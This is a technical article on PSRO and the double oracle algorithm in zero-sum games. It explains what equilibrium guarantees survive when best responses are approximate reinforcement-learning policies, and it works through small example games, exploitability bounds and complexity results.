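# What PSRO guarantees when its best responses are approximate reinforcement-learning policies

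## The PSRO loop and the guarantee it has with exact best responses

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is an algorithm for finding good strategies in games too large to solve directly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers have since applied methods built on it to the board game Stratego and the video game StarCraft. The algorithm keeps a small collection of policies for each player and works out how the players should mix among them. It then trains a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, against the opponent's current mixture. It adds the new policies to the collections and repeats.

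PSRO is based on double oracle, an older algorithm that provably ends at an equilibrium of the whole game. The proof requires every added policy to be an exact best response to the opponent's mixture of policies. It does not cover policies trained by reinforcement learning, because how close they are to a best response is unknown.

### Games, mixtures and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. We call the players row and column, and we write u(i, j) for row's payoff when row plays strategy i and column plays strategy j. If both players have finitely many strategies, these values form a payoff matrix.

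A strategy in this sense is a complete plan for playing the game. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a pure strategy for a game with many moves, such as poker, as a rule that picks one action in every situation the player can tell apart. It reserves the word "policy" for a strategy that reinforcement learning has produced. With twenty such situations and three actions in each, a player has 3²⁰ pure strategies, about 3.5 billion. The full game includes every strategy each player could use.

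A mixed strategy, or mixture, is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Row's mixture is x, column's is y, and u(x, y) is the expected payoff to row. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value v such that row has a mixture that secures an expected payoff of at least v whatever column does, and column has a mixture that keeps row's expected payoff to at most v whatever row does. Two such mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching alone.

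Algorithms for large games rarely reach an exact equilibrium, so we need ways to measure how far a strategy pair (x, y) is from one.

- A **best response** to y is a strategy that earns row the most against y, out of everything in the full game. Some pure strategy always achieves this maximum, because a mixture only earns the average of what its parts earn.
- An **ε-best response** earns at most ε less than a best response.
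- A player's **true gain** is the most it could add to its payoff by switching to any strategy of the full game. For row this is max u(i, y) − u(x, y), with the maximum over all of row's strategies i. For column it is u(x, y) − min u(x, j), with the minimum over all of column's strategies j.
- An **ε-equilibrium** is a pair from which no player's true gain exceeds ε. Each strategy is then an ε-best response to the other.
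- **Exploitability** is the sum of the two true gains.

When the two gains are added, the term u(x, y) cancels and leaves

exploitability = max u(i, y) − min u(x, j).

A pair with exploitability E is therefore an E-equilibrium, but an ε-equilibrium can have exploitability as high as 2ε. Lanctot and colleagues call the sum NashConv. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) defines exploitability as the average over players, which is half the sum in a two-player game.

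### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, wanted to route a robot through a building while an opponent hid sensors along the way. The robot's pure strategies are routes and the opponent's are sensor placements. Nobody could write down a matrix with a row for every route. Yet if the robot knew the probabilities with which the opponent used each placement, finding the best route would be an ordinary shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves exactly and fast. A procedure that returns a response to a given opponent mixture is an oracle, and double oracle uses one for each player:

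1. Give each player a population, meaning a finite set of strategies collected so far. One arbitrary strategy each is enough to start.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may choose only from its population. Linear programming does this exactly. The solution (x, y) is the restricted equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither player gains by switching within its own population.
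3. Call row's oracle for a best response r to y, and column's oracle for a best response c to x. Both oracles search the full game.
4. If r and c are both already in the populations, stop and return (x, y). Otherwise add them, fill in the new entries of the payoff table, and go back to step 2.

The two responses also bracket the value of the full game. Nothing earns row more than u(r, y) against y, so v can be no higher than that. Nothing holds row below u(x, c) when it plays x, so v can be no lower. The width of the bracket, u(r, y) − u(x, c), is the expression for exploitability given above. McMahan and colleagues therefore preferred to stop once the width fell below a chosen tolerance, which tells the user how far the current answer can be from the value. (They write the matrix as costs to the row player, which flips the signs.)

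The approach saves time when an equilibrium needs only a small part of the strategy space. On a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 8.4 seconds and 47 rounds, while solving the complete linear program took 104.2 seconds. Each round adds at most one strategy per player, so the opponent's population included fewer than fifty of the 328 placements. The advantage disappears if the equilibrium spreads over most of the strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, since its only equilibrium plays each of the three strategies with probability 1/3 and the loop has to add them all.

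### Why exact responses guarantee an equilibrium

The proof has two parts, one showing that the loop ends and one showing that it ends in the right place.

It ends because the populations can only grow. Let X and Y be the full strategy sets. Every round that does not stop adds at least one strategy that was missing from X's or Y's population, and strategies never leave. If the starting populations are X₀ and Y₀, there can be at most

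(|X| − |X₀|) + (|Y| − |Y₀|)

such rounds, where |X| stands for the number of strategies in X. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-DO*, a recent double oracle method for families of related inspection games, give this same cap.

To see that it ends in the right place, let (x, y) be the restricted equilibrium in the final round and let w = u(x, y). Since (x, y) is an equilibrium of the restricted game, no strategy in row's population earns more than w against y. The loop stopped, so the response r is in that population, and hence u(r, y) ≤ w. But r is a best response over the full game, so for every strategy i in X,

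u(i, y) ≤ u(r, y) ≤ w.

The same argument for column gives u(x, j) ≥ u(x, c) ≥ w for every strategy j in Y. So neither player can improve on w with any pure strategy of the full game, or with any mixture, because a mixture's payoff is an average of pure payoffs. Therefore (x, y) is an equilibrium of the full game, and w is its value.

The argument uses the optimality of r only in the first inequality of the displayed line. Without assuming that r is optimal, we could conclude only that r itself fails to beat w.

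An oracle may return a strategy that is new to the population but earns exactly w. If the other player cannot gain either, the restricted equilibrium is already an equilibrium of the full game, but a loop that only checks for new strategies continues unnecessarily. Using the width of the bracket as the stopping criterion avoids this.

Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds when the action sets are finite, the starting populations are not empty, the restricted games are solved exactly, and the best responses are exact over the full action sets. Under these conditions, it holds whichever strategies the loop starts from.

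For a game with 3.5 billion pure strategies per player, the guarantee only caps the number of rounds at about seven billion. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) shows that the number of rounds can indeed grow exponentially in extensive-form games (games laid out as a tree of moves) and in partially observable stochastic games. These results depend on how the algorithm breaks ties between several restricted equilibria or several best responses. Double oracle often stops early in practice, but nobody can count on a run finishing on a large game.

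### A three-strategy game

What happens before the final round matters for that reason, and McAleer and colleagues give a game small enough to follow by hand. Each player has three strategies. The entries are row's payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The game is symmetric because swapping the players only changes the sign of each payoff. Its value is therefore 0, and whatever is true of the row player at each stage is also true of the column player. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and strategies 1 and 3 draw.

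Both players start with only strategy 1. The restricted game has a single entry, 0, so in its equilibrium both players play strategy 1. The payoffs in the first column are 0, 1 and 0, so row's oracle returns strategy 2, with a true gain of 1. Column's oracle also returns strategy 2 with a true gain of 1, so exploitability is 2.

Both populations now hold strategies 1 and 2. In this restricted game, strategy 2 earns more than strategy 1 whatever the opponent plays, so the restricted equilibrium puts all its probability on strategy 2. Against column's strategy 2, row's strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn −1, 0 and 2. Row's oracle therefore returns strategy 3, with a true gain of 2. Column's oracle also returns strategy 3 with a gain of 2, so exploitability rises to 4.

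In the third round the populations contain every strategy, so the restricted game is the full game. A safe mixture (x₁, x₂, x₃) earns at least 0 against each column. Against column 3 it earns −2x₂, so x₂ must be 0. Against column 2 it then earns 2x₃ − x₁, so x₁ can be at most twice x₃. The safe mixtures are therefore strategy 3 alone and any mixture of strategies 1 and 3 with at most two thirds on strategy 1. The oracles find no better response, so the loop stops with exploitability 0.

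| Round | Each population | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | True gain of each player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | strategy 1 | strategy 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | strategy 2 | strategy 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | strategy 3 (among others) | nothing better | 0 | 0 |

With the averaging convention of Li and colleagues the last column would read 1, 2, 0.

With exact best responses, the guarantee covers only the final strategy, and exploitability can rise before then. In this small matrix game, stopping after the second round would leave a strategy twice as exploitable as the initial one, although mixing the same two strategies two thirds to one third would give an exploitability of only 4/3. McAleer and colleagues built a larger version, with nine strategies per player, in which double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last.

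The payoff table shows none of this. In all three rounds, the restricted equilibrium has a payoff of 0, equal to the true value of the game, and no player can gain by switching within its population. Only the oracles' outputs distinguish round 2 from round 3.

### From double oracle to PSRO

The robot problem could use an existing exact oracle. Video games and poker with a realistic deck usually have no comparable oracle. Lanctot and colleagues kept the loop but replaced the oracle with deep reinforcement learning. Their version starts each player with a single policy that acts uniformly at random, then repeats the following steps.

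1. For each player, run many episodes of the game. At the start of an episode, draw an opponent policy from the opponent's current mixture and hold it fixed. Train the new policy on the rewards.
2. Add the new policies to the populations.
3. Play the new policies against the existing ones and enter the average scores in the payoff table.
4. Compute new mixtures from the table.

Step 1 can use reinforcement learning because the opponent's mixture is fixed, which makes the opponent part of the environment and finding a best response a single-agent problem. The loop works with any learning algorithm and any rule for choosing mixtures in step 4. Best-responding only to the opponent's latest policy gives iterated best response. Weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past behaviour. If there are two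 players and step 4 computes an equilibrium of the restricted game, the loop is double oracle with policies as strategies and trained policies as responses. In discussions of guarantees, PSRO usually refers to this version.

Lanctot and colleagues give no theorem on what PSRO reaches when its responses are approximate. They state that double oracle is guaranteed to converge in two-player games, though it may have to enumerate the entire strategy space. They also remark that approximate responses are more feasible to compute and that fictitious play can handle them, citing earlier convergence results. Those results concern fictitious play, which averages over everything it has collected, and they do not automatically carry over to a loop that switches to a new restricted equilibrium each round. Four years later, in *Online Double Oracle*, Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared the running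 times of game solvers and listed PSRO's as unknown, giving its use of approximate best responses as the reason.

The 2017 experiments are consistent with a missing guarantee. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck in which exploitability is easy to compute, PSRO's exploitability fell faster early in training than that of neural fictitious self-play (a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks), but then levelled off and ended higher. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that neural fictitious self-play learns a more accurate mixture deep in the game tree, whereas PSRO mixes only at the start of the game, by drawing a whole policy. Their mixtures also gave every policy a minimum probability, which can by itself keep a pair of mixtures away from equilibrium. Weak responses are a plausible third cause, and the published curves don't separate the effects of the three.

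Researchers sometimes compute best responses exactly, instead of training them, to get a cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues, for example, used a language model to search for better ways of choosing the mixtures, and computed exact best responses and payoffs so that the variance of reinforcement learning would not obscure their results. This design suits their question, but low exploitability in such a benchmark is evidence about the mixing rule, and we can infer little from it about a run whose responses come from training.

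### The assumption that fails

PSRO departs from the conditions of the proof in several ways, some more serious than others. The payoff table contains averages over a finite number of plays, but more plays make it more accurate. Many implementations solve the restricted game only approximately, but a linear program can solve it exactly in the two-player zero-sum case.

The finiteness condition usually fails for neural networks, because they usually assign probabilities to actions, which allows infinitely many policies. Two training runs will practically never return the same policy, so the loop can't wait for a response that is already in the population. It has to stop when the gain from a new response is small. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that, for games with infinitely many strategies and continuous payoffs, double oracle still reaches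 an ε-equilibrium in finitely many rounds for any ε above zero. That proof also assumes exact best responses.

The requirement that best responses be exact is the condition with no such fix. The oracle supplies new strategies, and when it finds no improvement, the algorithm treats that failure as proof that none exists. A trained policy can be somewhat worse than the best response and still work well as a new strategy, but failing to find an improvement through training does not prove that there isn't one.

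Wang and colleagues use machine learning in double oracle and keep the guarantee. Their learned model ranks actions and proposes the starting populations. The algorithm then uses exact best responses over the full action sets, with up to 9,880 actions per player, to decide whether to accept the answer. A poor proposal adds rounds but cannot cause a false acceptance. In PSRO, by contrast, the learned component carries out the acceptance test itself.

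The difference is easy to write down. Let r be the policy that row's oracle returns against y. The measured gain is what r adds, u(r, y) − u(x, y). The oracle error ε is how much less r earns than a best response in the full game. By definition,

true gain = measured gain + ε.

With an exact oracle, ε is zero and the measured gain equals the true gain. With a trained policy, the measured gain is known up to sampling error, but ε is unknown. A measured gain of zero means only that the true gain equals ε, so an oracle that failed to find strategy 3 in the second round of the three-strategy game could end the run at an exploitability of 4. The guarantee assumes that the response is optimal over the full game, which fails in practice because training yields only the best policy found in one run.

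## What a restricted-game equilibrium says about the full game

On its own, a restricted equilibrium barely limits exploitability in the full game, because a strategy outside the populations may earn any payoff the game allows. To get a bound, we also need the measured gain of the oracle's latest response and an upper limit on the oracle error for both players. Exploitability is at most the sum of these four numbers, and in some games it equals the sum.

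### What the payoff table leaves open

Suppose that in the three-strategy game neither player's oracle finds strategy 3, perhaps because training never explores the moves it requires. In the second round, when both players play strategy 2, each oracle returns strategy 2 again because strategy 1 does worse. Both measured gains are 0, so the loop stops, although each player could gain 2 by switching to strategy 3, which makes exploitability 4.

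If we replace the payoff 2 with M, row 3 earns M against column 2 and row 2 earns −M against column 3. The run stays the same because it never plays strategy 3, but exploitability becomes 2M. For any M of at least 1, the payoffs range from −M to M, so the gap between the largest and smallest is also 2M. Exploitability, max u(i, y) − min u(x, j), can never exceed this gap, so the restricted equilibrium is as exploitable as any pair of strategies could be.

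A better rule for choosing mixtures from the payoff table wouldn't reveal the problem, because the table contains the same four numbers whatever M is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a related result for runs with exact oracles. For any rule that computes the mixtures from the restricted payoffs alone, and for every N, they construct a symmetric game with N strategies per player in which the populations either never contain an equilibrium or contain one only after the loop has added every strategy. In such games, a rule with access to the full payoff matrix could bring an equilibrium into the populations in at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies that the equilibrium mixes, but the full matrix isn't available for a large game.

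### The two-sided bound

Let (x, y) be the restricted equilibrium and w = u(x, y) its payoff to row. Row's oracle returns r against y, and column's oracle returns c against x. Nobody knows the exact error of a trained policy, so from here on ε_row and ε_col stand for upper limits on the two oracle errors. Since the true gain is the measured gain plus the oracle error, we have for row

measured gain ≤ true gain ≤ measured gain + ε_row.

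The same steps work for column with ε_col. Adding the two players' inequalities gives

g_row + g_col ≤ exploitability ≤ g_row + g_col + ε_row + ε_col,

where g_row = u(r, y) − w and g_col = w − u(x, c) are the measured gains. If the measured gains are 0.02 and 0.03 and neither oracle error exceeds 0.05, for example, exploitability lies between 0.05 and 0.15.

The left-hand inequality holds however badly the oracles perform, because a player can always switch to the policy its oracle found. How useful the right-hand inequality is depends on the values of ε, and the next section discusses where those could come from.

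This derivation doesn't require (x, y) to be a restricted equilibrium, so the bound holds for any pair of mixtures. The equilibrium property is useful when a trained policy earns less than w against y, which makes the measured gain negative. At equilibrium, every policy that x plays with positive probability earns exactly w against y, so the oracle can return one of those instead. This sets the measured gain to 0 and reduces the oracle error.

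The game with payoff M shows that the upper bound is tight. Both measured gains are 0 and both oracle errors are M, so the bound is 2M, which equals the exploitability. Since M can be any positive number, setting M = ε shows that we cannot guarantee exploitability below 2ε knowing only that both measured gains are zero and both errors are at most ε.

The bracket around the value of the game needs the same correction. With exact responses, v lies between u(x, c) and u(r, y). With approximate ones we can say only that

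u(x, c) − ε_col ≤ v ≤ u(r, y) + ε_row.

*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* stops the algorithm once the uncorrected bracket is narrow enough, and the proof that this works treats the responses' payoffs as exact maxima and minima. In the paper's one-dimensional experiments, the "best response" is the best point on an evenly spaced grid, so the plotted bounds can be slightly too narrow, by at most the amount the payoff can change between neighbouring grid points.

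### Whose oracle error affects which player

The sum of four numbers hides a difference that matters to anyone who plans to use only one player's strategy. The least that row's mixture x can earn is min u(x, j), and

min u(x, j) ≥ u(x, c) − ε_col.

Of the two oracles' errors, only column's affects this guarantee, because column's oracle is the one that computes a response to x. The guarantee is just as strong if row's oracle is very inaccurate.

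Row's oracle error matters when we ask how much better row could have done. The value v is the most that any mixture can secure for row, and we know only that v ≤ u(r, y) + ε_row. The shortfall of x is therefore at most

v − min u(x, j) ≤ g_row + g_col + ε_row + ε_col.

Both effects appear if column has an exact oracle in the three-strategy game while row's oracle still misses strategy 3. Column's oracle then returns strategy 3 in the second round, so in the third round row can choose between strategies 1 and 2, and column can choose from all three. If row plays strategy 1 with probability p, it earns −p against column 2 and −2(1 − p) against column 3. Row maximizes the smaller of the two at p = 2/3, where both equal −2/3. Column's equilibrium mixture is 2/3 on strategy 2 and 1/3 on strategy 3. Neither oracle finds an improvement, so the loop stops.

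| Oracles | Least that row's mixture can earn | Most that row can earn against column's mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only column's exact | −2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Both miss strategy 3 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

In the middle case, the restricted equilibrium has a payoff of −2/3. Row is guaranteed at least that much because an exact oracle computed the best response to its mixture, and strategies 1 and 2 allow no better guarantee. Row still falls 2/3 short of the game's value of 0 because its own oracle is weak. Column is in a worse position, since its mixture appears to win 2/3 per game in the run but can lose 4/3 to strategy 3. The uncorrected bracket has shrunk to the single number −2/3, so it doesn't contain the game's value.

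If only column's oracle is exact, row's guarantee is −M/(1 + M), which never falls below −1. If both oracles miss strategy 3, row's guarantee is −M, so the difference between the two cases grows with M.

Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, use one exact oracle and one trained oracle. In their game, attackers try to reach flags on a graph while defenders intercept them, and the payoff is the expected number of captures. The attackers choose one of three hand-written heuristics, and their oracle compares all three. The defenders always follow a single heuristic, but the defence chooses which part of the map each defender sees, using an oracle that is a network trained by reinforcement learning. Frost and colleagues repeat the claim that ε-best responses lead to an ε-equilibrium, but point out that nobody has proved an ε for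 their trained oracle.

When such a run ends and the attackers have no better heuristic, the restricted value is the most the defence's mixture concedes against these heuristics, apart from simulation error. The evidence on whether a better choice of views exists depends on the trained oracle. On a street map with 200 vertices, the method reduced average captures from 1.40 to 0.65 over ten random layouts. Some layouts showed no improvement, and for several of those the experimenters couldn't tell whether no better views existed or the oracle had missed them.

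They do identify one case that needs no ε. Captures can't be negative, so if the restricted value is 0, the defence can't gain anything more. One of their runs, on a 12-vertex grid, ended this way. For other values, the same reasoning only limits the gain. If a run ends at 1 capture, for example, the defence can gain at most 1, however poor its oracle.

The loop in these experiments stops when the restricted value changes by less than a threshold and the attackers have added no new heuristic. A small change in value would be poor evidence of convergence on its own. In the grid run, the value stayed at 1 after the defence added its first new set of views, because the attackers added a heuristic that beat it. The value later fell to 0.5 and then to 0.

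### A lemma about approximate responses and its stopping assumption

Lemma 2 of *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh and colleagues) states that double oracle converges to an ε-equilibrium if each player has access only to an ε-best response in each round. The proof argues that the process must stop because there are finitely many strategies. It then immediately concludes that, once the process has stopped, the true gain from deviating is at most ε.

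That conclusion needs an intermediate step, which depends on why the process stopped. In the paper's pseudocode, double oracle terminates only if neither population has changed since the previous round. Each oracle must then have returned a policy that its player already had. If r is in row's population, it earns at most w against y, and therefore

max u(i, y) ≤ u(r, y) + ε ≤ w + ε.

So the lemma is correct for a finite game with this stopping rule. If the loop stops for another reason, such as running out of computing budget, r may earn far more than w, and the true gain can be far above ε.

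A PSRO run that followed the pseudocode would practically never stop, since each training run yields a new network. Dinh and colleagues also describe, in their introduction, a loop that stops when the improvement becomes trivial. We can make this precise with a stopping threshold δ. If the loop stops once both measured gains are at most δ, the two-sided bound gives

true gain ≤ δ + ε

for each player. The final pair is a (δ + ε)-equilibrium, with exploitability of at most 2(δ + ε).

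The lemma's argument that the loop ends also needs replacing, because there are infinitely many possible networks. Suppose row's oracle returns r in some round with a measured gain above δ, and let s be any policy already in row's population. In the restricted equilibrium, s earns at most w against y, while r earns more than w + δ, so their payoffs against y differ by more than δ. Any two policies that row adds this way therefore differ by more than δ in payoff against some opponent. In a game with finitely many pure strategies, row can add only finitely many such policies, even if they randomise, and the same is true for column. The loop must therefore end, assuming exact payoffs and exact restricted equilibria, although the number of rounds may be enormous.

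This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the oracle. A bad oracle also reaches the threshold, often sooner than a good one, so the loop stopping is not evidence that ε is small.

Dinh and colleagues prove a second theorem about ε-best responses for their online method, in which players adjust their mixtures after every play instead of solving the restricted game. The adjustment rule's average regret tends to zero, where regret is a player's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. After T plays, with k policies in the final population, the average regret is at most √(k log k / 2T) + ε. The proof splits the run into periods in which the population stays fixed, and assumes that the oracle's response is already in the population during each period. If every call to the oracle produced a new network, k would grow as fast as T and the first term would not shrink.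 The poker experiments don't test this case, because they use exact best responses found by searching the game tree, with random noise added for the PSRO baselines.

A guarantee is possible even in a game with infinitely many strategies. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) gives an algorithm that uses ε-best responses to find an approximate equilibrium of an infinite zero-sum game, with a final error proportional to ε. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing whatever does best on the data so far.) Like double oracle, the algorithm enlarges a finite subgame until the subgame's approximate equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the full game. The theorem assumes that the algorithm makes finitely many oracle calls and that each response is within ε of the best, so a user with a trained oracle would still have to establish what ε is.

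### When the population covers the full game

Another bound doesn't involve an oracle. Suppose that for every strategy i in the full game, row has a mixture x′ over its population whose payoff is within d of i's payoff against every policy in column's population. Column's mixture y uses only those policies, so the payoffs of i and x′ against y also differ by at most d. Since x′ stays within row's population, it earns at most w in the restricted equilibrium. Therefore

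u(i, y) ≤ u(x′, y) + d ≤ w + d,

and row's true gain is at most d. If column's population satisfies the same condition, the restricted equilibrium is a d-equilibrium of the full game, with exploitability of at most 2d.

In the second round of the three-strategy game, strategy 3 earns 0 against column 1 and 2 against column 2. The closest match in the row player's population is strategy 2, which earns 1 and 0 against the same columns. The largest difference between their payoffs is d = 2, which equals the true gain.

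One can verify this condition when strategies are simple and payoffs vary smoothly. In one test game from *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, row picks a number s and column picks a number t, both between −1 and 1, and row receives 5st − 2s² − 2st² − t. Differentiating shows that the payoff changes by at most 11 per unit of s and at most 10 per unit of t. If each population consists of 201 evenly spaced numbers, every possible choice is within 0.005 of one of them. Then d is at most 0.055, and the restricted equilibrium is a 0.055-equilibrium without any best-response calculation. These populations are much larger than necessary, since the exact equilibrium needs only s = 0.2 for row and a mixture of t = 1 and t = −1 for column. A grid over the parameters of a neural network would be impossibly large.

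Checking coverage for neural policies raises the best-response problem again. The proof needs only that i earns at most d more than x′. By the minimax theorem, this weaker condition holds for every i exactly when row's population contains a d-best response to every mixture of column's population. The oracle-based bound needs such a response only to the restricted equilibrium's mixture y, so coverage is harder to establish.

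Even when a population contains a full-game equilibrium, the solver may return a restricted equilibrium that is exploitable in the full game. Suppose both players have only strategies 1 and 3 of the three-strategy game. These strategies draw against each other, so the payoff table is all zeros and every pair of mixtures is a restricted equilibrium. The solver may return the pair in which both players use strategy 3, which is an equilibrium of the full game, or the pair in which both use strategy 1, which has exploitability 2. In the second case, an exact oracle would respond with strategy 2 and the loop would continue, but an oracle that missed strategy 2 could end the run with both players still using strategy 1.

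### What population diversity can prove

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, try to improve coverage directly. They measure a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability of any pair of mixtures over the two populations. (They average over the players, as do Zhang and colleagues, so the figures in both papers are half of those used here.) They call the set of all mixtures of a player's policies the policy hull. They prove that population exploitability can't rise when the hulls are enlarged, and that it is zero exactly when the hulls contain a full-game equilibrium. Population exploitability is zero in the example with strategies 1 and 3, so PSRO can choose a poor mixture even when this measure is low.

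Earlier diversity methods favoured policies that produced new rows in the payoff table. Yao and colleagues show that this can favour the wrong policy. In their example, the row player can play rock, paper or scissors, or an improved version of each that also beats the plain version. The row player's population has plain scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and the column player's has only rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two. Improved scissors earns the same as plain scissors against these opponents, so it doesn't produce a new row, but an equal mixture of plain and improved rock does. Yet adding improved scissors raises the payoff that the row player can guarantee in the full game from 1/5 to 1/3, while adding the rock mixture leaves it at 1/5.

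The example also shows that a larger hull does not guarantee lower population exploitability. The rock mixture lies outside row's old hull, so adding it enlarges the hull, but population exploitability stays the same.

The method that Yao and colleagues propose, Policy Space Diversity PSRO, gives the oracle a bonus for policies far from the hull. Against y, the oracle maximises

u(r, y) + λD(r),

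where D(r) is the distance from r to the nearest mixture in the hull and λ sets the size of the bonus. They prove that if the oracle finds the exact optimum of this expression, each round enlarges a hull until population exploitability reaches zero, and that once neither hull can grow any further the method has found a full-game equilibrium.

The theorem does not cover trained responses. In the experiments, the oracle is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the method estimates D(r) by sampling mixtures from the hull rather than finding the nearest one. No result in the paper relates the resulting errors to d or to exploitability. In Leduc poker, final exploitability, averaged over three runs and converted to the sum used here, was 1.18 without the bonus, 0.71 with λ = 0.5 and 1.33 with λ = 5. A moderate bonus helped, but these populations were still well short of an equilibrium.

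Zhang and colleagues use population exploitability to choose which of several candidate policies to add. Their convergence theorems also assume exact best responses, for producing the candidates and for scoring them. In practice the scores come from trained opponents, and a weak opponent can make a population look less exploitable than it is.

The diversity bonus has a further consequence for anyone who wants to apply the two-sided bound. Let b be a best response to y. If r is the exact optimum of the expression above, then u(r, y) + λD(r) ≥ u(b, y), because b's own bonus can't be negative. Rearranging gives

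oracle error = u(b, y) − u(r, y) ≤ λD(r).

When r lies in the hull, D(r) is zero and r is a true best response, which is why the method can stop at an equilibrium. If r lies outside the hull, its oracle error can be as large as λD(r) even with perfect training, and its measured gain understates the true gain by the amount of that error. To measure the gain of the final strategies, a user should train another response with λ set to zero.

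## How accurate a learned best response can be shown to be

To put an upper limit on the oracle error ε, we need an upper limit on the best response's payoff. We can calculate that payoff exactly in a game small enough to search completely. For a policy trained as a deep network, the known theorems bound ε by quantities that depend on the best response itself, so a user can't work them out. Learning curves and repeated training runs can show a lower limit on ε, but the two-sided bound requires an upper limit.

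### A decision problem with a hidden opponent

The standard model for a single-agent problem, such as responding to a fixed mixture, is the Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. If the agent can't see the whole state, the process is partially observed, and the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen so far.

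PSRO's response problem is usually partially observed, because the responder doesn't know which opponent policy it faces in a given episode. In poker, the opponent's cards are also hidden.

Suppose two players play n rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with one point for each win and minus one for each loss. The opponent's mixture gives probability 1/2 to a policy that always plays rock and 1/2 to one that always plays paper. The best response opens with paper, which earns 1/2 on average. The opponent's first move reveals its policy, so the responder wins every remaining round and earns n − 1/2 in total on average. A responder without memory does best by playing paper every round, which earns n/2 on average. Its oracle error is therefore (n − 1)/2, which is 0.5 for two rounds and 499.5 for a thousand.

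### Hardness results

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares fully observed and partially observed problems. Known algorithms solve the fully observed kind in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The partially observed kind is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

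PSRO could tolerate a small ε, but Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) prove in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that approximating a best response is in general no easier than finding one exactly. One of their constructions translates into a game. Column picks one clause, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₄ is true", from a logical formula. Row doesn't see the clause and sets every variable in the formula to true or false. Row earns 1 if its assignment satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise.

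If column mixes equally over m clauses, row's best response is the assignment that satisfies the most clauses. Row then earns 1 if some assignment satisfies them all, and at most 1 − 1/m if none does. Telling these cases apart is the satisfiability problem 3SAT, which has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

Lusena and colleagues then widen the gap by chaining m² rounds. Column draws a new clause at random in each round, and row earns 1 only if it wins every round. If the formula is satisfiable, row can still earn 1. Otherwise, row's chance of winning every round is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is below e^(−m), or about two in a billion for 20 clauses. An oracle that always came within 0.9 of the best response would distinguish the two cases, since its response would earn at least 0.1 if the formula is satisfiable and almost nothing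 if it isn't. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time oracle can guarantee even ε ≤ 0.9 in every game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

In this construction, the row player observes nothing during play. Lusena and colleagues show that if the responder can observe and adapt, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best achievable payoff to within any fixed percentage unless P = PSPACE, which is even less likely than P = NP.

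Finding the best policy is still hard when we limit the policy's size. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that includes all of NP. Even calculating the exact payoff of a given small policy is hard, although we can estimate it by playing the policy many times.

The problem can be hard even with full observation. The polynomial-time algorithms take a list of all the states as input, but that list is usually far longer than the rules of the game. Lusena and colleagues prove that for some compact descriptions, even approximately solving a fully observed process takes more than polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

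These are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may come close to the optimum on many problems. They also describe an exception, an algorithm by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko (1996) for problems where each observation is compatible with at most a fixed number of states and the payoff is the probability of reaching a goal. A win-or-lose board game against a mixture of a few policies qualifies if those policies react only to the visible position, because only the opponent's choice of policy is hidden. The algorithm's running time still depends on the number of positions.

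### Exact search and tabular learning

If a computer can visit every possible course of play, it can find the best response by working backwards:

1. For each course of play, multiply the probabilities of the opponent's moves and of any chance events, such as the deal of the cards. Do this separately for each opponent policy and weight the results by the mixture.
2. Group together the points in the game that the responder can't tell apart. Starting with its last decisions, use the weights from step 1 to add up what each action earns across the group.
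3. Choose the action that earns the most, and use its payoff when evaluating earlier decisions.

The method assumes that the responder remembers its own moves and observations. It gives ε = 0 apart from rounding, and its running time is roughly proportional to the number of courses of play times the number of opponent policies. That running time doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the tree of courses is usually far larger than the description of the rules. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ observation sequences.

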